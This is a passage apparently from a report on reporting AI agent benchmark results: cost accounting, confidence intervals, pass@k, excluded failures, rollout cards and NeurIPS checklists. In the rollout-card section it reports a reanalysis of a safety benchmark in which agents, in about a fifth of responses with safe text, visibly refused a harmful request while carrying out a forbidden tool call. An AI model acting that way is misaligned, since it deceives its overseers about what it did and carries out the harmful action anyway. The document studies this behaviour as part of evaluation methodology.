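The tooling label shows whether an agent uses the benchmark's standard tools, its own interface to equivalent tools, or fully custom tools. This helps readers judge where an advantage comes from. Asta v0, the developers' own agent, leads the overall ranking by nine points, but some of that lead may come from its custom tools, since the runner-up, a simple general agent (ReAct with GPT-5), uses the standard ones.

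The two agents also show how an average cost can mislead:

| Category | Asta v0: score | Asta v0: cost per problem | ReAct: score | ReAct: cost per problem |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Literature understanding | 62.2 | $0.58 | 54.6 | $0.30 |
| Code and execution | 47.6 | $0.19 | 55.0 | $0.35 |
| Data analysis | 33.2 | $0.25 | 30.5 | $0.09 |
| End-to-end discovery | 68.8 | $12.57 | 36.1 | $0.49 |
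| Overall | 53.0 | $3.40 | 44.0 | $0.31 |

Overall, Asta v0 costs 11 times as much as ReAct. Almost all of the difference comes from end-to-end discovery, where an agent carries out a whole research project. On coding tasks, Asta v0 is cheaper than ReAct but scores lower. Developers of benchmarks with very different kinds of task should therefore report cost for each kind.

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a cheap agent. Bragg and colleagues found that some weaker models cost 3 to 25 times less per token than o3 or Claude Sonnet 4, but often took more steps or got stuck in loops, which could make the same agent twice as expensive to run.

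### A worked calculation

Providers charge different prices for different kinds of token. *OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-step tasks, distinguishes four: input tokens that the provider processes afresh, output tokens, tokens read from a cache and tokens written to it. The cost of a run is

cost = Σ (tokens of each kind × price per million tokens of that kind) / 1,000,000

Take an agent that attempts 500 tasks and uses 40 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens. Assume for illustration that input costs $3 per million tokens, output costs $15 per million, and there is no caching:

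| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| Input | 40 × $3 | $120 |
| Output | 5 × $15 | $75 |
| Total | $120 + $75 | $195 |
| Cost per task | $195 / 500 | $0.39 |
| Cost per solved task, if the agent solves 300 | $195 / 300 | $0.65 |

Cost per task is better for estimating the bill for a new batch of similar tasks. Cost per solved task also accounts for money spent on failures, but it can still make a weak agent look attractive. An agent that spends $20 on the 500 tasks and solves only 50 costs $0.40 per solved task, but it leaves 450 tasks unsolved.

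If the provider cuts both prices by 80%, as OpenAI did with o3, the total falls to $39, or about $0.08 per task and $0.13 per solved task, even though the agent hasn't changed. A reader who has the token counts can work out the new figures, but one who has just the old total of $195 can do so only if both prices change by the same percentage.

Such a change can reverse a ranking. A second agent might use 20 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens on the same tasks. At the original prices it costs $210, slightly more than the first agent's $195. If the price of output falls to $10 and the price of input stays at $3, the second agent costs $160 and the first $170. The second agent uses fewer tokens in total, 30 million against 45 million, so a paper that reported only token totals would rank the two agents differently from one that reported the original cost.

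### Choices that change the figure

**Cached tokens.** An agent usually resends its whole history to the model at every step, so the model receives the same text many times. Providers cache this text and charge less for reading it again. In the price list published with *TraceBench* (2026), a benchmark on finding the causes of events in time series, cached input costs a tenth of the normal price for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and about a fifth for MiniMax M2.7.

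If 30 million of the 40 million input tokens in the worked example came from a cache at a tenth of the price, input would cost $39 instead of $120, and the total would fall from $195 to $114. Some providers also charge extra for writing to the cache. A 25% surcharge on the other 10 million tokens would bring the total to $121.50.

Cache discounts have a large effect on cost because cached text makes up so much of an agent's input. When Bai and colleagues examined Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads were the largest category in both tokens and dollars, despite their low price. HAL's figure of $1,790 for running Claude Opus 4.1 with SWE-agent on 50 tasks doesn't yet include the cache discount, so the true bill was probably much lower. Caching also affects comparisons between harnesses. In the CORE-Bench study by Nadgir and colleagues, one harness didn't cache at all, which is one reason why efficiency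 measured in tokens differed from efficiency measured in dollars.

**Failed attempts.** Agents tend to use more tokens on tasks they can't solve. Bai and colleagues compared 230 tasks that all eight models solved with 100 tasks that all eight failed. GPT-5 used up to half a million more tokens per task on the failures, and Kimi K2 used about two million more. If failed tasks in the worked example cost twice as much as solved ones, an evaluator who counted only the successful attempts would report $0.28 per solved task instead of $0.65.

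Average costs sometimes exclude failed attempts whose cost is unknown. Nadgir and colleagues left two tasks out of one agent's average cost because they timed out before the software logged their usage. In a 2024 check with an older model, Kapoor and colleagues stopped LATS on one problem after five hours, counting it as a failure but excluding its cost. Both papers disclose these omissions, which probably make the agents look cheaper than they are, since an attempt that runs until the time limit is likely to be expensive.

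**Grader calls.** If a language model grades the results, its tokens add to the cost of the evaluation. At $0.05 per task, a judge would add $25 to the $195 in the example. Authors should list this cost separately, because people who repeat the evaluation will have to pay it but people who only use the agent won't. If the agent itself calls a judge, for instance to pick the best of several attempts, those calls are part of the agent's cost.

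**Development runs.** The final run often accounts for a small part of a project's cost. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific ideas, reports a total development cost of $11,364.33. Evaluators may also have to discard runs. The HAL team had spent about $1,000 on one τ-bench agent when they found that its prompt contained examples from the test set.

Development costs matter to a buyer when an agent needs tuning before use. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues tuned the prompts of a question-answering agent based on GPT-3.5 to be both accurate and short. The tuning cost $2.71, against $0.03 for a standard method, but it reduced the cost per 100 questions from $0.38 to $0.17, so the savings covered the extra expense after about 1,300 questions. A company with millions of questions could ignore the tuning cost but a researcher with 200 could not, so a single figure that combines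 tuning and use would help neither of them.

**Subscriptions.** Some people use agents through a monthly plan, which makes the cost of one evaluation arbitrary. If a $200 plan covered the 500 tasks in the example, each task would cost $0.40, or $0.10 if the evaluator ran four such evaluations that month. Bai and colleagues argue that subscriptions suit chatbots better than agents because an agent's token use is hard to predict. On the same task, a model's most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as its cheapest. For a published score, authors should report the tokens used and their cost at list prices, and mention the subscription separately.

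Reporting costs requires usable logs, which commercial products don't always provide. *NatureBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific coding tasks, ran several outside models in Claude Code and found their output-token logs incomplete. It estimated the missing counts from the length of the text, at about four characters per token, and marked the affected costs with an asterisk. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research, computes costs after every message in its own harness, so it can stop a run that exceeds the budget, but Claude Code and Codex returned the cost only after a complete turn.

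Models that researchers run on their own machines have no per-token bill. For these models, *OmniStepBench* uses the price of a hosted version as a reference and states that this isn't the measured cost of running the model locally. Without that statement, readers might mistake the figure for an actual expense.

### The case against dollar figures in model research

Many researchers avoid dollar figures for good reasons. A scientific measurement shouldn't change because a company revises its price list. Large providers can also charge less because of their scale, regardless of how good the model or method is, and the same model may cost different amounts from different providers. Researchers therefore often use parameter counts or training compute instead.

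Kapoor and colleagues accept this for model research but not for buying decisions. A buyer wants to know the price, so a measure that doesn't reflect price changes is less useful. Substitutes for price can also favour whoever chooses them. Mistral promoted its Mixtral 8x22B model with a chart that used active parameters, the part of the model that processes each token, as a stand-in for cost. On that chart, an earlier model, Mixtral 8x7B, appeared to cost about as much as Llama 2 13B, but one provider was charging twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B.

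Even researchers who don't care about prices need to control for spending, because otherwise they can't tell whether an agent did better because of its design or because it had more tries. Token counts are enough if every agent in a comparison uses the same model and the paper reports input and output tokens separately. They are a poorer measure across different models, because a large model does more computation per token than a small one and not all models divide text into tokens the same way. Computation would be a better measure, but outsiders usually can't determine it for a closed model.

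Kapoor and colleagues expected the cost ratios in their HumanEval experiment to stay stable, because nearly all the money went to one model. But with the older version of GPT-4, LATS cost $360.02 and warming cost $3.88, so the ratio between them rose from 55 to 93. The two versions had different prices and may also have behaved differently, and the older LATS figure appears to come from a single run. The conclusion that LATS was far too expensive holds at either ratio, but the exact ratio depends on the model version and the price list.

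Authors can serve both researchers and buyers by publishing the count of each kind of token, a dollar figure, and the date of the prices. Researchers can ignore the dollars, and buyers can replace the old prices with current ones. The token counts also let a reader calculate the cost using either AstaBench's frozen price list, which is better for comparing agents on a leaderboard, or the prices on the day of the run, which are better for checking an evaluator's budget.

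## Reporting repeated runs, failures and the records behind a score

Evaluators should repeat runs if their budget allows, because two runs of the same agent rarely give the same score. Under the ABC, developers should report a confidence interval or a similar measure. The right interval depends on the claim, because estimating how good one agent is requires a different calculation from deciding which of two agents is better.

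### The interval around one score

Suppose an agent attempts *N* tasks once each and solves a share *p* of them. The standard error is the typical distance between this score and the one the agent would get on a very large set of similar tasks:

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *N*)

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. If an agent scores 60% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points, and the interval is 60% ± 4.3 points. With the same score on 50 tasks, the margin is 13.6 points, so the agent's true success rate could plausibly be from 46% to 74%.

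The formula is an approximation and fails for scores near 0% or 100%. For example, an agent that solves 50 out of 50 tasks would get an interval of zero width. The formula also assumes that tasks are independent, which is doubtful for SWE-bench because its tasks come from only 12 projects.

Running the agent again can't remove all of this uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Even if neither model ever changes its answers, either score could easily change by five on another 100 questions of the same kind, so a lead of two is little evidence that one model is better.

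### Variation between tasks and variation between runs

Wang splits the variance of a result into a part that comes from the tasks and a part that comes from the runs. For tasks that an agent either solves or doesn't, this means

*p*(1 − *p*) = variance of *p*ᵢ across tasks + average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the agent's chance of solving task *i*. An agent that always solves the same 300 of 500 tasks varies only between tasks, and every run gives 60%. An agent with a 60% chance on each task varies only between runs. The standard error of a single run is 2.2 points for both, and nobody can tell from that run which kind of agent they have.

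Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of 12 combinations of model, harness and temperature ten times on SWE-bench Verified. The standard deviation of the score between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make runs repeatable. On one Django task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens and then differed by a few words. One run then searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

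Scores on a single task can vary much more between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, Qwen scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another. A single task like this can also produce an apparent lead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one configuration led by 0.054 on a group of tasks. It had gained 0.300 on just one of them, and the runs weren't repeated, so it is unclear whether that gain was stable.

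If the 60% agent's runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, its standard error of 2.2 points combines that with 1.6 points from differences between tasks, since 1.5² + 1.6² is about 2.2². Averaging many runs would therefore reduce the 95% margin from 4.3 points to about 3.1, but no further. With a fixed budget, adding tasks is usually better than adding runs. For this agent, one rollout on each of 500 tasks gives a standard error of 2.2 points, whereas ten rollouts on each of 50 tasks give 5.3. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends balancing the number of tasks and trials against the budget.

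Most people use a benchmark to judge an ability that extends beyond its tasks, so a standard deviation from reruns alone understates their uncertainty because it omits the variation between tasks. Authors can ignore that variation if they care only about the tasks in the benchmark, as with a list of famous open problems. The US standards agency NIST has tested statistical models that separate the sources of variation and estimate each question's difficulty, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks.

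### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

When two agents attempt the same tasks, readers can compare them task by task. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, writes the difference on task *i* as

*D*ᵢ = *Y*ᵢ,B − *Y*ᵢ,A

with the agents' labels swapped here, where *Y* is 1 if the agent solved the task and 0 if it didn't. The average of *D*ᵢ is the gap between the scores. Its standard error is √(Var(*D*) / *N*).

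Suppose agent A solves 300 of 500 tasks and agent B solves 320:

| | B solves it | B fails |
|---|---:|---:|
| A solves it | 275 | 25 |
| A fails | 45 | 155 |

B leads by 4 points. Both agents ran the same 500 tasks and disagreed on only 70, so the variance of *D* is 70/500 − 0.04², or 0.138. This gives a standard error of 1.7 points and an interval from 0.7 to 7.3, which supports the claim that B is better. If the agents had earned the same scores on separate sets of tasks, the standard error would be 3.1 points and the interval would run from −2 to 10, so B might well be worse.

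A reader can do this calculation only if both authors publish results for each task. Otherwise, the reader can use Wang's rule of thumb, based on comparisons of many pairs of models, that the variance of the paired difference is usually close to *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of one model's result. By this rule, two agents near 60% on 500 tasks have to differ by about 4.3 points for the gap to be convincing. In the example, 4 points were enough because the agents are more alike than a typical pair.

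Pairing works even better with repeated measurements. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same model. An unpaired analysis could not distinguish them. In a paired analysis, the gap was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs each agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real gap at the usual 5% significance level. Their figures match the standard formula

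*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the gap, both in points.

| Real gap | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

At $195 per run, the price in the worked example on cost, 36 runs would cost $7,020 for each agent. Those runs would show which agent is better on these 500 tasks, but not on others, because σ comes from reruns of the same tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) instead uses 52 runs of each pairing of coding agent and model on a single task, which is a good way to study randomness but a poor way to rank agents.

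Some evaluators save money by running only part of a benchmark. Huang replayed published results as if the evaluators had stopped early, then checked whether the partial results led to the same verdict on each pair of agents as the full results. Huang allowed at most 5% wrong verdicts in each direction and at most 25% unresolved comparisons. Meeting these limits took 15% of the tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, and 25% in τ-bench, but 90% in SWE-bench Verified. Huang keeps unresolved comparisons in the denominator and limits their share because a method could otherwise look reliable by deciding only the easy cases.

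### One attempt, the best of several, or all of them

Authors who run each task several times can report three quite different scores. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* do. If an agent solves a task in *c* of *m* attempts, the estimates for that task are

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

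pass^*k* = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For a task solved in 3 of 10 attempts, pass@1 is 30%, pass@2 is 53% and pass^2 is 7%. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

Bjarnason and colleagues report these figures for two of their agents:

| Agent | All five succeed | One attempt | At least one of five succeeds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
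| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |

An author could truthfully report any score from 15.5% to 52.9% for DeepSWE-preview. Pass^*k* matters most for work such as customer service, where an agent has to handle the same request correctly every time. Pass@*k* is useful when someone can easily recognise a correct answer.

The meaning of "best of *n*" depends on whether the benchmark's grader or the agent picks the best attempt. If the grader picks it, the score is pass@*n*, which a user can't achieve without the hidden tests. If the agent picks one attempt using its own tests or a judge, and the grader receives only that one, the score is a fair single-answer result for a more expensive agent. Authors should state which they mean, along with *n* and the cost of all the attempts.

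### Errors in the denominator

Dropping crashed rollouts raises the score, as in the earlier example of a server outage. If an agent solves 300 tasks in 500 rollouts and another 20 rollouts end in infrastructure errors, dropping those 20 raises the score from 60% to 62.5% (300/480). Rerunning them could give anything from 60% to 64%. Readers can work out each of these figures if the paper reports the number of solved tasks, infrastructure errors and total rollouts.

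Excluding errors is reasonable when they have nothing to do with the agent. But an agent that starts a very large computation may cause its own crash, and long, difficult tasks give a server more time to fail. Dropping those rollouts would remove hard tasks from the score. Authors should therefore set the exclusion rule before they see the results and apply it to every agent. *RoboSeed* (2026), a reporting protocol for robotics, calls for reporting both retries and exclusion rules so that readers can verify the denominator.

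How an evaluator treats missing patches can also change a comparison between agents. Masters and colleagues examined public SWE-bench Verified results for SWE-agent and Agentless, both using GPT-4o. SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless submitted none for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing patches count as failures. Scoring only the submitted patches reduces that lead to 13.3 points because it excludes more of SWE-agent's failures.

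### What a usable failure breakdown contains

Developers can't tell what to fix from a count of failures alone. Moghadasi and Ghaderi give full marks for a failure breakdown only if it names the categories, counts the failures in each and attributes them to tasks or classes of tasks. The original SWE-bench paper remarks that models "tend to write primitive Python code". This is informative but gets no marks because it comes without counts.

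Their model case is the AgentBench paper, which sorts rollouts into five outcomes: context limit exceeded, invalid format, invalid action, task limit exceeded, and complete. A table gives the distribution for each of the eight environments. "Complete" presumably means that the rollout ended normally, so readers still need to know how many of those rollouts gave wrong answers.

For the 200 unsolved tasks in the example above, a breakdown might list 120 wrong final states, 35 timeouts, 15 tool errors, 10 loops and 20 infrastructure errors, with the task identifiers for each category. The identifiers let another team check whether its own agent timed out on the same tasks. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's run manifest has fields for the counts but not for the identifiers, so authors who use it should attach a list of them.

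A single label per failed run can still hide other failures in that run. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), a benchmark built from equipment logs, compared final answers with the full records of 216 failed runs. The final answer passed in 123 of them, and checking it alone found every recorded failure in only 14. Authors should therefore say whether their categories describe the first thing that went wrong, the last, or everything they found.

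### Fifty repositories, none with failures beside the score

Evaluation software rarely produces such counts by default. In April 2026, Masters and colleagues audited 50 repositories that calculate benchmark scores, training metrics or leaderboard ranks, including SWE-bench harnesses, training frameworks, general evaluation libraries, and benchmarks of web use and tool calling. Each repository had to be actively maintained and do its own aggregation. The second requirement ruled out the main repository of the agent platform OpenHands, for example, because its evaluation code is stored elsewhere.

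Masters and colleagues read the code at a fixed commit and looked for seven ways in which a failure can disappear:

- A crash in the scoring code becomes a score of zero, as in the training library verifiers.
- Training software discards a whole group of rollouts because they all got the same score.
- An interrupted run never saves its current task, which happened in mini-swe-agent.
- The average covers only rollouts that reached the scoring step, as in WebArena.
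- A failed tool call late in a rollout wipes out the earlier steps too.
- An unreadable reply from a language-model judge becomes a fixed score. The testing tool promptfoo gives zero.
- Developers build training data from rollouts that a harness marked as successful, including any it marked wrongly.

These faults can bias scores in either direction. Scoring a crashed run as zero lowers an agent's score, while averaging only the runs that finished usually raises it.

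None of the 50 repositories showed the number of failed, errored or skipped rollouts beside the headline score. Masters and colleagues put 11 in the most severe category, where failures silently change the reported number. Another 31 dropped failures without a visible count, and 9 logged them away from the score. These counts add up to 51 because OpenAI's simple-evals was counted twice, as its code for SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, handles failures differently from the rest. The SimpleQA code records an unreadable grade as "not attempted", which one of the reported accuracy figures excludes.

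Inspect AI, an evaluation library from the UK's AI Safety Institute, comes closest to a good example. It reports errors for individual samples by default, but users often turn this off, and the library then doesn't give a count for each type of error.

Each finding points to specific lines of code, so others can check it. But Masters and colleagues chose the repositories deliberately and don't offer the result as an estimate for all agent software. The audit also covers only what the software displays, and a careful author could count the errors by hand and report them in the paper. Some faults in the code may not affect the published score. The audit puts SWE-bench in the most severe category, partly because its code removes empty patches before aggregation, but missing patches count as failures in the published 15.6-point gap between Agentless and SWE-agent.

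### Thirty-seven discrepancies and a re-grading experiment

The same study lists 37 discrepancies in how software reports results: 22 in task success, 9 in cost or token counts and 6 in timing. In one case, two tools logged 260,421 and 130,213 tokens for the same request because one counted cached tokens twice. SWE-agent reports the total cost of all attempts at a task, but mini-swe-agent reports only the cost of the last attempt.

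The catalogue is weaker evidence than its size suggests. By Masters and colleagues' own classification, only 5 of the 37 entries compare two ways of scoring the same output, request or rollout. Four of those concern tokens or cost, and the fifth compares SWE-agent with Agentless, which wrote different patches. Many of the other entries involve differences in more than the reporting. In the best-known example, a 14.9-point gap for LLaMA-65B on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the two evaluation programs also used different prompts. One of the timing entries compares the speed of two training frameworks, which is a real difference in performance.

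The re-grading experiment is more convincing because it holds the saved outputs fixed and changes only the rule:

| Benchmark | Rules compared | Change in score |
|---|---|---:|
| HumanEval | Two ways to run the code | 0.6 points |
| GPQA (science questions) | Two ways to extract the answer | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Missing patches count as failures, or not at all | 2.3, in the gap between two agents |
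| BrowseComp (web research) | Fixed rules or a language-model judge | 4.2 |
| τ-bench | Check the final database, or check the tool calls | 16.9 |
| MLE-bench | Beat the median human entry, or win a gold medal | 20.9 |

The largest change is the least worrying. On MLE-bench, 34.2% of the saved submissions beat the median and 13.3% earned gold, but nobody would expect these figures to match, and a clear label prevents confusion. The τ-bench result is more troubling because both graders are meant to identify solved tasks, yet switching between them reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If papers named the grader, readers would know that the two scores aren't comparable, but they would need the rollouts to find out which grader was right.

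### What a rollout card contains

Masters and colleagues therefore propose that authors publish a rollout card with each score. It has three main parts:

- **The rollout record** holds the task, the state of the environment, the agent's messages and tool calls, the results it received, the files it produced, timings and errors.
- **The list of reporting rules** gives the code or version and the settings behind each published score.
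- **The drops manifest** lists what each rule left out, including the fields it didn't read and the rollouts it excluded.

The card also lists any limits on access, licensing or reuse. For the agent with 20 infrastructure errors, the card would contain all 500 rollouts and could list two rules, one giving a score of 60% and the other 62.5%. The drops manifest for the 62.5% rule would list the 20 excluded rollouts. A reader who thinks the agent caused five of the errors could put those five rollouts back and get 300/485, or 61.9%.

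The files are plain text in a standard data format, so they don't require any particular evaluation software. Masters and colleagues' own software can log which fields a scoring script reads and automatically fill in part of the drops manifest. Authors still have to describe other losses themselves, such as the score ignoring the order in which several agents worked. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that authors can also still pick the most flattering rule, but readers can try another.

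Saved rollouts can settle disputes, and they also let researchers do new analyses without running the agents again. Masters and colleagues reanalysed saved rollouts from GAP, a safety benchmark that checks whether agents refuse harmful requests. Of the 4,855 responses with safe text, 1,002 (20.6%) came with a forbidden tool call. In nearly all of these, the agent visibly refused the request while carrying out a forbidden action. In MAESTRO, a collection of saved multi-agent runs, the median failed run used 78,523 tokens, compared with 11,586 for the median successful run.

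Records should include what the model received as well as what it wrote. The logging tool in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) saves the complete context before every model call. It also stores the model name the researcher requested and the one the provider reported, which can expose some unannounced model substitutions.

Even complete records don't guarantee identical results. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a repeat analysis of 4,641 published pairs of rollouts in which four of the six tables matched exactly. The two with confidence intervals differed slightly until the researchers used a supported version of the programming language, so the card should also identify the analysis software. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) recommends publishing the exact input files instead of instructions for regenerating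 them, and counting a file as verified only if it is present and its hash matches.

### The Minimal Reproducible Evaluation Package

A shorter proposal appeared in April 2026. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, survey systems that predict how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. In an appendix, they propose a Minimal Reproducible Evaluation Package with five parts:

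1. the exact commits of the environment and the task set
2. full logs of observations, actions and results, sufficient to replay a failure
3. an automatic classification of failures
4. statistics that show uncertainty and spread, not just an average
5. a statement of which conditions the evaluation tested

The conditions are that predictions stay coherent over many steps, respond to changes in the agent's actions, and obey the rules of the environment. The five failure categories also come from world modelling. They include compounding error, where small mistakes grow over a long sequence, and state aliasing, where the model treats two different situations as the same. The categories would need adapting for a coding agent that times out or refuses a task.

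| | Rollout card | Evaluation package |
|---|---|---|
| Full rollout records | Yes | Yes |
| Rule behind each score | Yes | Not listed |
| Excluded data | Yes | Not listed |
| Failure categories | Raw errors and statuses | Five named types |
| Uncertainty | Readers can calculate it | Required |
| Defined file format | Yes | No |

The package is a useful reminder that logs need a statistical summary, but one of the statistics it recommends can mislead. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarter of results and averages the rest. Applied to individual passes and failures, it would turn a 60% success rate into 70%. The interquartile mean makes more sense for graded scores. Chu and colleagues say that two parts of the package, automatic failure classification and the mapping of test conditions, still need new tools. Authors can provide the other three with existing software.

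### Privacy, licences, storage and leaked answers

Rollouts may contain passwords, personal messages or a company's private code. Masters and colleagues don't require authors to publish everything. A card can contain the full record, a redacted or restricted-access version, a derived summary or only a description, as long as it states what is missing and why. They removed credentials from their own release.

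Software can do some of the redaction. *LogDx-CI* (2026), a benchmark on diagnosing failed software builds, automatically removes web addresses, access keys and machine names from its logs. *ProductWebBench* (2026), which tests agents on website changes, leaves out credentials, private billing data and temporary workspaces. Automatic filters work well for text with a recognisable pattern, but they may miss a customer's medical history in an ordinary sentence. Redaction can also remove words that a grader needs, so authors should check that the published score can still be reproduced from the redacted files.

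Licences cause a similar problem when a rollout contains someone else's data. Masters and colleagues record the licence of each source and leave out original datasets they aren't allowed to redistribute, so readers have to get those from the owner. This is reasonable but limits what outsiders can check. Of the 21 cards in their release, only 11 contain full multi-step traces. The cards for MLE-bench and SWE-bench contain submissions and verdicts, which are enough for re-grading but not for studying how the agents worked.

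Storage is the weakest objection, because storing rollouts costs very little compared with generating them again. The τ-bench card takes up about 91 kilobytes per rollout, so 500 rollouts would need about 45 megabytes. MAESTRO's records average 4 megabytes each, or 2 gigabytes for 500. At that size, even the 60,000 rollouts that Bjarnason and colleagues collected would take about 240 gigabytes.

Leaked answers are harder to deal with, because a successful rollout often contains a complete solution that a future model could learn from. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes two safeguards. Every released file will carry a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets model developers find and exclude the file. The researchers also keep a private set of newly generated problems to detect contamination. The private set is the stronger protection, because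 the canary works only if developers look for it.

When the tasks are private, authors can restrict the full records to auditors and publish one row per attempt, with a neutral task number, the result, the error type and the cost. Outsiders couldn't re-grade the answers, but they could check the score's denominator, calculate an uncertainty interval and make a paired comparison with any other agent whose results use the same task numbers. Shared results databases could also hold these rows without exposing any answers.

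## Answering a conference's checklist

Run manifests and rollout cards are voluntary, but NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a completed checklist with every paper. It uses the same form for proofs, image classifiers and agents, so researchers who submit agent papers have to work out what a general question about "experimental details" means for an agent run.

### From the 2019 form to the 2026 form

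The NeurIPS checklist goes back to the ML Reproducibility Checklist, whose history Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) describe in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*. Its designers proposed it in late 2018 in response to recurring gaps in the methods of machine-learning papers, and drew heavily on the journal Nature's checklist for the life sciences. NeurIPS tested it on the final versions of its 2018 papers and made it mandatory in 2019, both at submission and for the final version. Authors answered each question yes, no or not applicable and could add a comment.

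The 2019 form was designed for trained models, so it covered items like hyperparameter ranges and the split between training and test data. The answers already showed how differently authors can read a general question. For 87% of submissions, authors said they had clearly defined their metrics and statistics, yet for 36% they considered error bars not applicable. Only 9% of submissions listed theory as their main subject, too few to account for the 36%.

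ICML and EMNLP adapted the checklist in 2020, and AAAI required its own in 2021, as Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023) note in *Reproducibility in NLP*. By 2024 the NeurIPS form had 15 questions, including several on ethics, licences and social impact. The 2026 form, part of the paper template from NeurIPS (2026), adds a sixteenth on the use of language models in the research. Authors now justify every answer in one or two sentences, and NeurIPS publishes the answers with the paper.

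### What a sufficient answer looks like for an agent run

Seven of the 16 questions matter most for an agent's score. The middle column summarises the NeurIPS guidelines, and the right column applies them to agents.

| Question | What NeurIPS wants | What an agent paper should give |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Limitations | Strong assumptions, few datasets or runs, factors that affect performance | Known benchmark faults, omitted tasks, possible leaked solutions, dependence on one harness |
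| 4. Reproducibility | Some way for others to reproduce or verify the main results, even with a closed model | Prompts, harness version, model name, run date, saved rollouts |
| 5. Data and code | The exact command and environment, with scripts for the new method and the baselines | Harness and grader at fixed commits, a container digest, one command per reported score |
| 6. Experimental setting | The details needed to understand the results | Sampling settings, reasoning effort, attempts per task, limits, tools, internet access |
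| 7. Statistical significance | Error bars or tests for the main claims, and what variation they capture | Numbers of tasks and runs, and whether the interval covers tasks, runs or both |
| 8. Compute | Type of machine, memory, time per run, total compute | The same, plus tokens, dollars, the date of the prices and grader calls |
| 12. Existing assets | Credit, licence and version | The exact release of the benchmark and of any borrowed harness |

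The justification can be short, because its purpose is to tell readers where to look. For question 7, an author might write, "Yes. Section 5 gives 95% intervals for the average of five runs on 500 tasks, covering variation across both tasks and runs." Answering "Yes, see the results table" would also satisfy the form, but readers would have to guess what the error bars mean.

The guidelines for question 7 are the most detailed and suit agents well. Authors should explain how they calculated the error bars and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. They should also avoid symmetric error bars that include impossible values. For an agent that solves 2 of 50 tasks, the usual formula gives 4% ± 5.4 points, which extends below zero.

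Question 8 is the closest to a question about cost. NeurIPS asks authors to report the compute for each run, the total, and whether the project took more compute than the reported experiments, for example because of failed or preliminary ones. The last item applies directly to discarded agent runs. The rest of the question fits hosted models less well, because authors can describe only the machine that ran the harness.

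### What truthful answers can leave out

Suppose a team runs an agent based on a hosted model on SWE-bench Verified and reports a score of 62.5%. The team answers yes to all seven questions. They describe the agent, link to the code, list the temperature and step limit, and give an interval of ±4.3 points. They report that the harness ran for nine hours on a server with 32 cores and 128 gigabytes of memory. For question 16, they explain that the agent is built on a language model.

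All of this could be true without the paper mentioning any of the following:

- The score leaves out 20 rollouts that ended in infrastructure errors.
- The agent writes three patches for each task and submits the one it judges best.
- The agent had internet access and could have found the human fixes.
- The run took place in March, and the provider has since updated the model.
- The model calls cost $4,000.

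Some of these facts might be in the code, and NeurIPS lets authors put the full experimental details there or in an appendix. But a reader would have to know what to look for. The cost wouldn't be in the code, and the checklist has no question about tokens or dollars.

Question 4 asks whether the paper discloses *all* the information needed to reproduce the main results, to the extent that it affects the paper's main claims. This could cover most of the list, and on a strict reading the team's "yes" is false. But authors have to judge which information affects their claims, so a team that never suspected internet access of raising the score can answer yes in good faith. Authors can fill in a specific field, such as those in a run manifest, without knowing whether that detail matters.

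Authors can solve much of this by attaching a manifest as an appendix and citing it under questions 4, 6 and 8. They should still put the number of attempts, the excluded rollouts and the harness in the main text, because the NeurIPS (2026) handbook for authors and reviewers does not require reviewers to read supplementary material.

The handbook's section on agents covers the use of agents and language models as research tools. Authors must describe this use if it is an important, original or non-standard part of the method, but needn't mention spelling checks or basic help with code. The general criteria that NeurIPS (2026) gives main-track reviewers don't mention harnesses or rollouts either. They describe a superbly written paper as one that gives an expert enough information to reproduce the results.

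### The Evaluations and Datasets track

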